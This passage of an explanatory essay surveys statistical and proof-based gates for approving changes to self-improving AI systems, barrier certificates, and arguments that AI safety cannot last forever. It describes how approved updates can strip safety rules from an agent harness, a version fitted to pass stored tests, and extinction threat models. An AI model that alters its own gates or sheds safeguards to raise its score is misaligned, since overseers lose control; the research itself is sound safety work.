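2. The gate freezes the chosen candidate, the current version, the scoring rule and the design of the test.
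3. It reserves the candidate's share of the budget, α_k, before any test results come in.
4. It runs both versions on freshly drawn tasks, and accepts the candidate only if the test succeeds at level α_k.
5. It records the result and the spent share, and the next proposals start from whichever version is now in place.

The evidence must be fresh because developers may have fitted the candidate to the old tasks, even unintentionally. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) gives the extreme example of a version that makes the right decision on every stored test case and the wrong one on all other data. That version would get a perfect score on a fixed benchmark.

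One of the tests works like a series of bets. The gate starts with one dollar and, before each comparison, stakes a fixed fraction of its money on the candidate doing better. It accepts the candidate if the money reaches 1/α_k dollars. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the bets are fair at best, and the chance of ever reaching that amount is at most α_k. With a 5% budget, the threshold is $40 for the first change and $2,200 for the tenth. Because α_k limits the chance of a wrong acceptance over the whole sequence of bets, testers can check the total as often as they like.

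The proof of the lifetime guarantee is short. If the kth change is bad, the gate accepts it with probability at most α_k, whatever has happened before. If the change is good, accepting it is no error. Either way,

P(change k is bad and the gate accepts it) ≤ α_k

Adding up these chances, as with the risks of separate steps, gives the guarantee:

P(the gate ever accepts a bad change) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ

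This holds even if later proposals depend on every earlier result, as they will in any system that learns from its rejections.

With probability at least 1 − δ, then, every accepted change raises the expected score. This assumes that the scoring rule and the mix of tasks stay the same, and that the system cannot alter the gate, the test data or the record of how much of the risk budget has been used. Wu and colleagues put all of these in a protected layer, so their system can rewrite only the parts of itself outside that layer. They also point out that the guarantee does not cover rare catastrophic losses. A change that improved the average score but added a tiny chance of disaster could legitimately pass the gate.

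### How the budget performed in simulations

Wu and colleagues tested the gate on a program for numerical integration that could move between seven settings. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 proposed changes each. With only a quick screen of eight comparisons per change, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one bad change, while none did with the budget. The program also ended up solving 77.7% of its tasks instead of 75.8%, but the gate needed about 8.9 times as many comparisons.

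A simpler gate gave every change the same full test, with a fixed error limit of 5% and no lifetime budget. It also accepted no bad changes and reached the same final score, using about 7% fewer comparisons. When the researchers required more accuracy from the integration program, even the quick screen made no errors, so the extra testing had no benefit.

This is better than expected from the error limit alone. If all 40 changes were bad and each test erred independently 5% of the time, 87% of runs would accept at least one. The bad changes in this problem were evidently easy for a full test to detect.

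The two gates differed more in a second set of simulations, where the evidence was noisier. The gate with the fixed limit accepted bad changes in 3.4% to 4.0% of runs, compared with 0.15% to 0.2% for the gate with the budget. But nearly all the difference came from changes that had no effect, which do little damage. The budget also blocked useful changes. In the simulations where even the best changes gave only a modest gain, it reduced the number of useful changes accepted per run from 1.3 to 0.3.

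So the simulations give little reason to prefer a lifetime budget for a run of only 40 changes. In a longer run, if bad changes keep arriving and the gate's actual error rate stays above some fixed positive level, the gate will eventually accept one, whereas a lifetime budget sets the same limit on total risk for 40 million changes as for 40.

In a small real test, the gate accepted a change to an image classifier that raised its accuracy on held-out images from 65.4% to 77.4%. The gate then rejected a second change that had looked 0.4 percentage points better in development but showed no gain in 25,000 fresh comparisons.

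### Gradual decline through approved updates

Wu and colleagues credit much of this approach to an earlier study of medical software, *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019; published in *Biometrics* in 2021). The study responded to a proposal by the US Food and Drug Administration. Until then, the agency had approved only "locked" algorithms, which could not change after approval. It was considering letting companies update their algorithms under rules agreed in advance.

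The main concern in the study was "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. If each new drug can be slightly worse than the one before and still be approved, approved drugs can get steadily worse over a long series.

In one simulation, a diagnostic program initially detected about 79% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and cleared about 79% of healthy ones (its specificity). The rules let an update lose up to five points on one measure if it gained on the other. Each update the simulated manufacturer proposed lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the two measures took turns losing. A gate that compared each update only with the latest approved version accepted about nine of them, and both measures fell to about 72%. A gate that compared each update with every earlier approved version, and also limited its total errors, kept both at about 78%.

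Most of those nine approvals were correct under the first gate's rule, so a smaller error rate would not have prevented the decline. The problem was the tolerance, which the Statistical Gödel Machine avoids by requiring each change to improve a single score, though this protects only what the score measures.

In Feng and colleagues' simulations, the gate limited bad approvals to an average of 0.2 in any window of 15 time points, with no guarantee over its lifetime. It recovered its budget as old decisions passed out of the window. Across 100 such windows, this limit permits up to 20 bad approvals on average. With an unlimited window, the gate would use up its budget without recovering any, and would gradually lose the ability to approve anything. Statisticians call this "alpha-death", after the usual symbol for an error rate. Feng and colleagues concluded that their automatic policies could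 not control errors indefinitely without a large loss of usefulness. They suggested that human experts might carry out a thorough review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the earlier guarantee holds only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. In a simulation where the better of two versions kept switching, the error-controlled gate ended with a program that scored about 63% on both measures, while the original would have scored 77%. An accepted change can itself alter the conditions. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) reuses the Gödel machine's spending rule and corrects the test for the shift each edit causes, but Wu and colleagues report that the safety of the whole combination remains unproved.

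Small tolerances can also compound in an agent that decides on its own modifications. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study an agent whose choices are always within some small ε of the best available. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the agent values each future step at 99% of the one before, so that it can expect at most 100 units in total. Discounting makes distant losses look small today, so a tolerance of 0.01 now can allow a loss of 0.02 that arrives 69 steps later, a loss of 0.04 after 138 steps, or the loss of all value from about step 920 onward.

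This is a worst case, in which the agent can modify itself without limit and nobody corrects it. Tětek and colleagues also found that agents with slightly wrong goals or beliefs do not get worse over time in this way, as long as they always choose the best action according to those goals and beliefs.

### Why improvement can stop

As the shares of the budget shrink, good changes are less likely to pass. Wu and colleagues calculated how often the best possible test, limited to 512 observations, would accept a change with a real but modest benefit. The test would accept the change 62% of the time if it came first, 15% if it came tenth and 4% if it came fortieth.

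In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Arsenios Scrivens proves a general limit of this kind. Suppose the gate receives some evidence about each change, and let L be the likelihood ratio of that evidence, meaning how many times more probable it is for a good change than for a bad one. The gate accepts a change when the evidence falls in some set A. Write f for the false acceptance rate, the probability of A for a bad change, and g for the true acceptance rate, the probability of A for a good one. Converting a probability for good changes into an average over bad ones means weighting by L, so

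g = average over bad changes of (L if the evidence is in A, otherwise 0)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

g ≤ C × √f

where C² is the average of L² over bad changes. If the gate has to cut its false acceptances a hundredfold, the ceiling on its true acceptances falls tenfold.

Scrivens uses Hölder's inequality, which is more general and replaces √f with f^β for some β below one. If the good and bad evidence follow overlapping bell curves, β can be as close to one as we like. Suppose the false acceptance rate falls as 1/k², roughly as in the budget above. With β = 0.75, the true acceptance rate is then at most a constant times 1/k^1.5, which also has a finite sum. By the first Borel–Cantelli lemma, the gate will accept only finitely many good changes. The same argument works for any schedule 1/k^p with p above one.

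The limit can be severe. Suppose the evidence for each change is a single score, and good changes average one standard deviation higher than bad ones. The gate handles a million changes, and its false acceptance rates may add up to at most one, which allows a rate of one in a million per change if split evenly. The threshold must then be 4.75 standard deviations above the average bad change, which is 3.75 above the average good one. Only 0.0087% of good changes reach it, so even if all million changes were good, the gate would accept about 87.

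Scrivens compares this with a gate that accepts a change only after proving it safe. If such proofs succeed for half of the good changes, this gate would accept 500,000. The statistical gate's budget is already very loose, since it allows one bad acceptance on average if all the changes are bad. With a total budget of 1%, the statistical gate would accept about two good changes in a million.

Schedules that are only just summable, such as 1/(k ln² k), are an exception. In the bell-curve example, the ratio of g to f eventually exceeds any power of ln k, so the true acceptance rates have an infinite sum and improvement can continue indefinitely. But it would be extremely slow, because the limit of 87 in a million applies however the same budget is divided.

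Wu and colleagues prove a related limit without this exception. Suppose the evidence about any one change can never favour a good change over a worthless one by more than a factor of C. Then g is at most C × f, and the expected number of acceptances over all time is at most C × δ, however the designer divides the budget. Evidence from a fixed number of pass-or-fail comparisons always has such a maximum factor. Bell-curve evidence has no maximum, because an extreme enough result can favour a good change by any factor. The slow schedule relies on this. For 512 comparisons, C can be 2^512, a number with 155 digits, so the limit shows that acceptances must stop but is useless for predicting when they will.

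### Gathering more evidence for later changes

Both limits assume that the evidence about each change stays equally strong. This fits the gates Scrivens considers, which classify the changed parameters as safe or unsafe based on a few of their features. But a gate that runs the candidate on tasks can get stronger evidence by running it on more of them.

Wu and colleagues give a formula for how many comparisons are enough. If the change truly raises the score by μ, and the gate may miss it with probability m, it needs about

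(2/μ²) × [√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/m)]²

The table applies this to a 5% budget for an unknown number of changes, with an 80% chance of accepting the improvement.

| Change | Comparisons needed, gain of 10 points | Comparisons needed, gain of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2,000 | 203,000 |
| 10th | 3,300 | 327,000 |
| 1,000th | 5,800 | 577,000 |
| 1,000,000th | 9,300 | 926,000 |

The millionth change needs less than five times as much evidence as the first, because the evidence required for the kth change grows only with the logarithm of k. (The lead in MAKER's votes grew the same way.) A gate that meets this rising requirement can keep accepting 80% of such changes forever, at a total risk of 5%.

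Endless *improvement* is harder. A score that cannot exceed 100% has room for only ten gains of 10 points, or a hundred of 1 point. For improvement to continue forever, the gains must shrink toward zero, and each halving of the gain quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. The size of the remaining gains then affects that number far more than the shrinking risk budget does.

A gate that checks only whether each new version is good enough does not have this problem. Sun and colleagues built one for AI analysts, which are agents that run statistical tests on data, for example to decide whether two drug products are equivalent. The gate accepts an update only if the new version's false positive rate is below a limit in every simulated scenario. It simulates new data for each update and divides a lifetime risk budget of 0.5% among the updates, giving the kth update a share proportional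 to 1/k². The required number of simulated studies rises only from 1,414 at the first update to 4,050 at the thousandth.

In two trials of ten updates each, false positive rates reached 9.8% and 18.3% against a target of 5% when nobody checked the updates. With the gate, they were at most 4.5% and 4.4%, and the analysts kept 82% and 96% of the detection power that the best valid updates would have given them. The guarantee covers only the simulated scenarios. It limits the chance of ever deploying a bad version, but an approved analyst may still be wrong in up to 5% of the cases where there is nothing to find, so one that runs forever will keep making errors.

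*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how far approved changes can improve a harness, the set of prompts, tools and code around a fixed language model. It shows that gains add up safely over a finite run if the error probabilities fit within a total budget. It also proves that, in the worst case, the resources needed to confirm an improvement grow at least in inverse proportion to the remaining gap to a perfect score.

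Their own gate can also stop approving improvements too early. It lets a candidate's results change by a set amount on tasks the agent already did well, then counts that whole amount as a possible loss. If the allowance is 5% and each task either succeeds or fails, the gate cannot approve any further improvement to an agent that succeeds on 95.2% of tasks, even with perfect measurement. A second rule, which measures the candidate's actual losses, can approve improvements beyond that point.

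In an experiment on Python programming problems, lack of evidence seems to have been the main obstacle to approving changes. The gate approved only two of 288 proposed changes, though about a third appeared to meet the target in a later, more careful audit. Cai and colleagues also construct a case in which a genuine improvement leaves the agent unable to find another. A gate that judges each change by its immediate effect on the score would accept that improvement.

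### Gates that require a proof

The alternative Scrivens recommends uses none of the risk budget, because it never accepts an unsafe change. It starts from a verified version with a safety margin m, such as the smallest distance a robot keeps from any obstacle. If the robot's path shifts by at most L for each unit of change in its parameters, then every version whose parameters are within m/L of the verified version's is safe, and the gate only has to measure how far the parameters have moved.

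In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) reports that this method made no false acceptances in systems with up to 17,408 parameters, while all 18 classifiers in the comparison failed to combine limited risk with continued improvement. The method is much harder to apply to large models. For GPT-2, Scrivens had to estimate L from samples, which turns the proof into another statistical claim. At seven billion parameters, the proven safe region has room for about two training steps.

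The 500,000 acceptances also don't measure progress. If the region stays centred on the original version, every accepted version lies within the same short distance of it, however many the gate accepts. To go further, developers have to verify a new centre, and the comparison leaves out the work of doing that repeatedly.

A proof also protects only against what its definition of safety rules out. In the GPT-2 test, a version counted as safe if its errors in predicting text stayed below a set limit. Meeting that limit has little to do with whether the model would help someone do harm. When Scrivens replaced a simple safety check with a stricter one of 50 prompts, the new check found 20 violations that the old one could not detect.

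### Approved changes that remove safeguards

Statistical gates have the same weakness, and stronger evidence can make it worse. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) studied agents whose harness contained four overlapping safety rules, such as never using another person's password. As long as one remaining rule is enough to prevent the harm, deleting another has almost no visible effect. Liu and Long proposed such deletions one at a time and recorded which ones various gates accepted.

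A gate that accepted any change with a better score on 40 tasks let through 48% of the rule deletions in one environment, mostly by chance. A significance test cut this to 4%. But in another environment, deleting the rules did help the agent finish its tasks, because the rules used up so many of its limited steps. Over all the experiments, the significance test accepted 9 of the 292 deletions that had little or no real benefit to the score, and 46 of the 92 that had a clear benefit.

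Those 46 would not count as errors under any risk budget, because the score did improve. Larger tests made such deletions easier to approve. When one rule lowered the success rate by 15 percentage points, a gate that used 20 tasks per decision kept all six of its harnesses protected, while a gate that used 40 lost protection in all six. The extra evidence allows a gate to keep accepting real improvements, but also to accept the removal of any safeguard that lowers performance.

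Testing for harm as well as success only partly helped. One gate checked for harm in every relevant task and still accepted three deletions in a row. The final harness misused passwords in 2.5% of runs with the original model, but in 57.5% when the researchers moved it to a weaker one. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) argues more generally that a safety analysis must examine the separate parts that an update changes, not just the update as a whole. So and colleagues found that the overlapping protection was preserved when developers forbade any change to the safety rules, or when the gate disabled each remaining rule in turn and checked that the others still prevented the harm.

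## Guarantees that cover every future step at once

A lifetime budget divides the allowed risk among the steps. Sometimes a single argument can bound the chance of ever failing without such a division. In this section, a step is any change in the system's situation, from a self-modification to a hundredth of a second of balancing, and failure is permanent.

### A billion self-modifications

This idea came up in 2013 in the comments on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post announcing a draft paper on "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the researchers behind the paper, wanted an AI system to be able to modify itself a billion times without a significant independent chance of critical failure each time. Logical proof appealed to him because, if the system proves every modification safe from the same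 axioms, the doubt about those axioms counts only once, however many modifications follow.

One commenter replied that the risks only had to fall fast enough for their sum to be small. Another doubted that anything would make them fall that fast.

Jacob Steinhardt said he would first try a supermartingale, a randomly changing quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. Each step may still go wrong, but the chance of moving towards failure is balanced by the chance of moving away from it.

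In an example by Benja Fallenstein, a civilisation controls some share of the universe's resources and is ruined forever if that share reaches zero. Suppose its strategy keeps the expected future share at least as large as the present one. Since the share can never exceed 100%, a civilisation that controls 90% must have at least a 90% chance of never being ruined. The supermartingale here is the share it does *not* control. But Fallenstein objected that this mostly restated the problem, because everyone already wanted a positive chance of never failing and the condition gave no method for achieving one.

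Steinhardt answered that the restatement suggested a rule. A designer could combine risk and knowledge of the world into one quantity and forbid any action expected to raise it. The system could then take a risk only if it expected to learn enough to reduce later risks. Yudkowsky asked where the probabilities would come from. He argued that statistical testing could supply them only if conditions stayed the same, because every change of context would break the guarantee. Steinhardt replied that not all statistical tests need that assumption.

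### Barrier certificates

Steinhardt had already applied the idea to robots. Steinhardt and Tedrake, in *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, built on a 2004 method by Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas for finding what engineers call barrier certificates. A barrier certificate gives a score to every state of a system and its surroundings, and meets three conditions:

- The score is never negative.
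- It is at least one in every unacceptable state.
- From any acceptable state, the expected score after the next step is no higher than the present score.

If such a score exists, the chance of ever entering an unacceptable state is at most the starting score, B₀. To prove this, imagine freezing the system when it first fails, so that its score stops changing. The expected score still never rises, so after N steps it is at most B₀. Let p be the chance that the system has failed by then. Failed runs have a score of at least one and all other runs have a score of at least zero, so the expected score is at least p. Therefore

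p ≤ expected score after N steps ≤ B₀

The limit doesn't depend on N, so it covers the whole future. The betting test in the Statistical Gödel Machine relies on the same argument.

Fallenstein was right that this restates the problem. The true chance of ever failing from each state meets all three conditions, so a certificate with a starting score below one exists exactly when the system has some chance of never failing. But the restated problem is easier to work on, because any score that meets the conditions will do, even a crude overestimate, and checking the conditions requires looking only one step ahead.

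### A random walk away from danger

Suppose a system's safety margin is a whole number. At each step it grows by one with probability 0.6 or shrinks by one with probability 0.4, and the system fails if the margin reaches zero. Let the score be (2/3)^d, where d is the margin. The score is one at zero, and its expected next value is

0.6 × (2/3)^(d+1) + 0.4 × (2/3)^(d−1) = (2/3)^d × (0.4 + 0.6) = (2/3)^d

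so it never rises in expectation. For this walk, the score is also the exact chance of ever failing.

| Starting margin | Chance of ever failing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 1.7% |
| 20 | 0.03% |
| 40 | about 1 in 11 million |

A system that starts with a margin of 20 fails in about 3 runs in 10,000, even though about 400,000 of its first million steps reduce the margin. This agrees with the summability theorem. The margin grows by 0.2 a step on average, so the systems that survive move away from danger, and their risk per step falls fast enough to have a finite sum.

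However, the margin must be free to grow. Suppose it can never exceed 20, so that a good step at 20 leaves it unchanged. Then the chance that the next 20 steps are all bad is always at least 0.4^20, or about one in 91 million, so the system is certain to fail eventually. On average, it lasts only about 50,000 steps.

### Letting the score rise a little

Many useful scores rise slightly in expectation at some steps. Steinhardt and Tedrake use a relaxed condition, with bounds very similar to ones that Harold Kushner published in the 1960s. If the expected score may rise by at most c₁ at the first step, c₂ at the second, and so on, the same proof gives

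chance of failing within N steps ≤ B₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N

The limit remains useful over an unlimited life only if B₀ and all the allowances add up to less than one. Suppose the starting score, B₀, is 1%. With a constant allowance of one in 100 million per step, the limit is 2% after a million steps and reaches 100% after 99 million. If the allowance at step n is 0.01/[n(n + 1)], the limit never exceeds 2%.

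An infinite sum of allowances doesn't prove that the system will fail, because the score may be a poor one. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) gives an example in which a number starts within 0.25 of zero and has to stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps. Each step adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The obvious score is zero inside the range and one outside it. But at the edge, the next step has an even chance of leaving the range, so the allowance must be one half at every step. Over ten steps the allowances add up to five, which is useless as a limit on a probability. A smoother score, a fourth-degree polynomial, limits the chance of failure to about 17%, while the true chance is below 2%.

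### Why random disturbances can rule out a certificate

If the acceptable states form a bounded region, a continuous score has a lowest value somewhere in it. From there, a disturbance can only raise the score or leave it unchanged, so the expected score rises unless the system is certain to stay in the lowest-scoring states. This is why Steinhardt and Tedrake say that no true supermartingale exists for their systems unless the noise vanishes near the point where the system settles. The uncapped random walk avoids this problem because its score keeps falling as the margin grows, so it has no lowest-scoring state.

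Gaussian noise, the usual bell-curve model, has no maximum size. If the region is bounded, every step has at least some fixed chance of pushing the system out of it, so failure is certain in the long run, as *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) points out. Laurenti and Lahijanian's broader claim, that the chance of lasting safety is zero unless there is some region the system never leaves, is not true of unbounded regions. For example, if a margin d grows by 0.2 a step on average, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, then e^(−0.4d) is a valid score, and the chance of ever reaching zero from a margin of 20 is at most 0.034%.

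Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) prove in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* that, when disturbances are limited in size, a system has a positive chance of staying in a bounded safe region forever from some starting state if and only if the region contains a core that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. They compute such a core, then use random samples of the disturbances to estimate the chance of reaching it safely within a limited time. Finite data can therefore support a guarantee for an unlimited future, because the risk is zero once the system reaches the core. The proof assumes that the disturbances at different steps are independent and that the engineer knows exactly how the system responds to them.

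Where no core exists, engineers settle for a limit on the chance of failure over a fixed period. Steinhardt and Tedrake studied a pendulum balanced upright under Gaussian noise. For a fairly wide range of starting positions, they proved that the chance of it leaning more than 30 degrees within an hour, or 360,000 steps, was below one in a thousand. If that limit grew by one in a thousand every hour, it would reach 100% after about six weeks. The pendulum would probably last far longer, since Steinhardt and Tedrake estimated the true chance of failure in the first hour at about one in ten billion.

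The gap between guaranteed and calculated lifetimes can be large in other cases too. For a spoked wheel rolling down uneven ground, a simple model of walking, one version of the method guaranteed at least an even chance of lasting 50 impacts. Another version, which approximated the noise, gave 12,647 impacts. A direct calculation puts the average life at 643,600 impacts.

### A limit at every decision can still fail overall

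A safeguard can stay within its limit at every decision and still leave a total risk of harm close to one. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) shows this for a probabilistic shield, a program that blocks an agent's riskier actions. For each action, the shield calculates the chance of avoiding harm if the agent takes that action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. It allows the action if this chance is at least a set fraction, say 99%, of the highest chance the agent could achieve.

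In Cano Córdoba's example, an agent chooses between a cautious action and a reckless one. With illustrative numbers, the cautious action has a 0.1% chance of disaster and otherwise makes the agent safe forever. The reckless action has a 1% chance of disaster and otherwise returns the agent to the same choice. The shield allows the reckless action because an agent that takes it once and then chooses the cautious one still has 99% of the best possible chance of avoiding disaster. But the shield repeats this calculation each time the agent returns, so it always allows the reckless action. An agent that chooses it 99.99% of the time has about a 99% chance of disaster, and one that always chooses it is certain to reach disaster eventually.

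The shield fails because it evaluates every decision as if the agent will be careful from then on. The barrier argument suggests a fix that uses the chance of disaster under the safest behaviour as the score. This score starts at 0.1%, and each reckless action raises its expected value by about one percentage point. If the shield caps the total of these increases at five points over the agent's whole life, it will allow five reckless actions and then only the cautious one. The chance of disaster is then at most 5.1%.

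### Learned certificates and long-run decay rates

Finding a score by hand is hard, so researchers have trained neural networks to do it. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) trains two networks together, one to control the system and the other to serve as its certificate. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) uses certificates to find lower and upper bounds on the chance that a system controlled by a neural network stays safe forever. A low upper bound shows that the system itself is unsafe, but if only the lower bound is low, a better score might raise it. A learned score gives a guarantee only after someone has checked that it meets the conditions in every relevant state, including those absent from the training data.

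Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, take a different approach for systems that cannot stay safe forever. If eventual failure is certain whatever a robot does, the chance of lasting safety is zero everywhere and cannot help to choose between controllers. They therefore estimate how quickly the chance of survival shrinks. Under fairly general conditions, the chance of surviving t steps from state x is eventually close to

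c × φ(x) × γ^t

where c is a constant, φ(x) measures how safe the state is compared with others, and γ is the chance that a system that has already survived for a long time will survive one more step. In the long run, the risk per step is 1 − γ. For the capped random walk, γ is about 0.99998. Two controllers with γ of 0.999 and 0.9999 are both certain to fail, but in the long run the chance of survival halves about every 690 steps with the first and every 6,900 with the second.

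EigenSafe learns γ and a safety score for each action from recorded behaviour, without a model of the system. In one experiment, a robot arm had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan without a spill or a collision. The researchers trained EigenSafe on 150 successful attempts and 203 failures. At each step, the robot chose from 50 possible actions the one with the tenth-highest safety score, because the highest-scoring action was more likely to be unlike anything in the data. In 20 trials, this worked better than imitating all the demonstrations or only the successful ones. In a run without this filtering, the safety score fell when the robot gripped the bowl poorly, before any almonds spilled.

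There is no proof that the real risk is as low as these learned estimates. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on examples of failure, may overestimate safety early in training, and can wrongly classify unfamiliar situations as safe. Researchers could not accept 203 failures, as they did with almonds, if the failures caused irreversible harm.

### What is missing for language-model agents

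The pendulum's state consists of two numbers, its angle and its speed, and engineers can write down how both change. The state of a language-model agent includes its conversation and memory, the files and accounts it can change, and the people who respond to its messages. Nobody can model all of this reliably enough to calculate how a score would change from every possible state. It is also unclear what the score should measure.

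In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) attempt to guarantee safety across conversations in which a user tries to manipulate a model into giving harmful answers. They represent each conversation as a point in space and measure its distance from the unsafe region. If each turn has a probability of at least β of staying safe and keeping a set share of that distance, the chance of staying safe for k turns is at least β^k. When β is 98%, the guaranteed chance is about 90% for five turns but only 13% for a hundred. The condition doesn't require the distance to recover, so the guarantee shrinks as it would under a constant risk per turn.

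The guarantee also covers only small changes to expected messages, such as five edited characters, so it doesn't cover a determined user who writes something entirely different. Because their theoretical conditions often give no useful value for β, Liu and colleagues estimate it from 100 samples for each group of similar conversations. By the rule of three, even 100 clean samples would show with 95% confidence only that β is above about 97%.

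Monitoring an agent throughout its life is not enough to produce a trustworthy risk score. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system that continually estimates the risk from a deployed AI system's data, hardware and models, and adjusts their use to stay within a budget. It can't observe expected harm directly, so it infers hidden risk levels from the AI system's behaviour. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about that behaviour and the risks behind it.

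If the model of the world is fixed, the chance that it is wrong counts only once toward the total risk. Yudkowsky wanted this property from proofs. For example, if there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and a certificate limits the risk to 0.1% when the model is right, the total risk is at most 1.1% over the system's whole life. But if the agent keeps meeting new software, new users and new kinds of attack, each change adds another chance that the model no longer fits. The sum of those chances must then be finite too.

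Simple certificates are possible for narrow risks. Suppose an operator gives an agent 1,000 permits for irreversible actions and never renews them. Each such action has at most a one-in-100,000 chance of causing permanent harm, whatever has happened before, and all other actions are harmless. The score is the number of remaining permits divided by 100,000 until harm occurs, and one afterwards. Each irreversible action uses up a permit, which lowers the score by enough to offset the chance that the action causes harm and raises the score to one. The score starts at 1%, so the chance of ever causing permanent harm is at most 1%. The score is easy to calculate, but the operator still needs good evidence that the one-in-100,000 limit holds in every situation the agent might meet.

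## Whether safety can last indefinitely

Some researchers argue that no advanced AI system can stay safe forever, whatever its designers do. If they are right, the methods in the earlier sections can only postpone failure. Here a step is usually one year, and failure means human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe.

By the summability theorem, proving that failure is certain requires showing that the risk at each step, given survival so far, stays above the corresponding term of a series of numbers with an infinite sum. Showing that the risk never reaches zero is not enough.

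### The perpetual safety machine

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compares the problem to perpetual motion. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* (2024), he says that controlling superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at everything, would take a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers impossible. He argues that the AI would keep learning, changing its own code and dealing with hostile people, and that humanity would get no second chance. Its makers would have to write the most complex software ever without a bug on the first try, then keep it bug-free for a hundred years or more.

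In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break this argument into premises, including some that Yampolskiy left unstated. One unstated premise is that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. This is probably true, but software doesn't have to be free of bugs to be safe. It can contain thousands of bugs, none of which could cause a catastrophe.

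The comparison with perpetual motion is also weaker than it looks. A perpetual motion machine must by definition run without outside energy, whereas people can keep supplying safety measures with computing power, inspections and repairs, much as they wind a clock. Conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion, but nobody has proved a similar law for safety.

*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) adds that a general intelligence can make mistakes in infinitely many ways, while an attacker needs only one weakness. But infinitely many possible failures can have a small total probability, just as infinitely many yearly risks can.

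His most important premise is that safety can never reach 100%. In the interview he says that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, might reach 99.9%, and that exponentially more resources would bring it closer to certainty. But a system that makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years would still have problems.

That is about 3 × 10^18 decisions. If each carried an independent risk, keeping the total risk to 1% would require a risk of about 3 in 10^21 per decision. But as with Yudkowsky's axioms, doubt about a single proof counts only once, however many decisions it covers.

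Yampolskiy's argument is stronger if the system keeps rewriting itself, because each new version needs a new proof, with its own chance of error. He doubts that anyone could verify such a system, since it could store parts of its code elsewhere. That would make its safety very hard to prove, but the system could still be safe without a proof.

His remark about resources suggests how the risks might add up to a finite total. Suppose that ten times the resources make the yearly risk ten times smaller. If resources grow by 3% a year, the risks over all time add up to about 34 times the first year's risk, so a first-year risk of 0.1% gives a total of about 3.4%. If resources grow by a fixed amount each year, the risk in year t falls roughly as 1/t, and failure is eventually certain. Yampolskiy gives no reason to think that resources would grow in the second way.

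Yampolskiy concludes that people cannot permanently control superintelligence and that no safe design exists. He says that the best possible result is a "probabilistically safe" system, and that AI can become safer in proportion to the effort people make. A probabilistically safe system could still have a high chance of never failing. Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on those who think that control is possible. It is reasonable to demand such a proof before anyone builds a superintelligence, but the lack of one doesn't show that control is impossible.

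### Side effects that outrun control

In *Designing for perpetual control*, Remmelt Ellen develops the comparison with perpetual motion. Ellen imagines a machine that keeps modifying itself in response to the world, and asks whether it must end up in an unsafe state if only a tiny fraction of its possible modifications are safe. The answer also depends on how the machine chooses its modifications. Almost all strings of letters are nonsense, but writers can still produce meaningful text because they don't choose letters at random.

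Ellen's fuller argument, which he credits to the systems theorist Forrest Landry, gives a reason why a machine might be unable to steer away from danger. It concerns AI systems that maintain themselves and make their own parts without human help, and it has five steps:

1. Control works through feedback. The system has to detect an effect, predict its consequences, compare them with what is safe, and correct them.
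2. The system's parts have far more physical effects on their surroundings than it can detect or correct, and the share it can control shrinks as the system becomes more complex.
3. Some of these side effects happen to help the parts that cause them to survive or multiply. Those parts become more common, as in biological evolution, even if no one planned it.
4. Machines thrive in conditions that people can't survive. Making computer chips, for example, involves extreme temperatures and toxic chemicals.
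5. The environment therefore shifts toward what the machines need, and eventually people die out.

Ellen concludes that nobody can give a valid guarantee that the long-term risk of extinction will stay below an acceptable level, and that this risk approaches certainty over time. Only the second conclusion would make lasting safety impossible, because the first could be true even of a system that happened to stay safe forever.

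If the environment did shift steadily in this way, the risk would rise over time and its sum would be infinite. But the argument assumes that evolution is stronger than the system's efforts to correct it. In the earlier example with a randomly changing safety margin, a system that starts with a margin of 20 will almost certainly never fail if 60% of its steps are good, but is certain to fail if only 40% are. If a system can't track all its side effects, some of its steps will be bad, but it doesn't follow that the bad steps will outweigh the good ones.

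A system also does not have to track everything. A thermostat keeps a room warm without following each molecule of air. An AI system could monitor the things people depend on, such as temperature, oxygen and known poisons, and correct any harmful change whatever its cause. Ellen worries that the lethal effect might be something nobody thought to monitor, or might be too small to detect until it had grown. Either could happen, but for extinction to be certain, the risk per step would have to stay high enough that its sum over all steps is infinite. Ellen and Landry do not show that it would.

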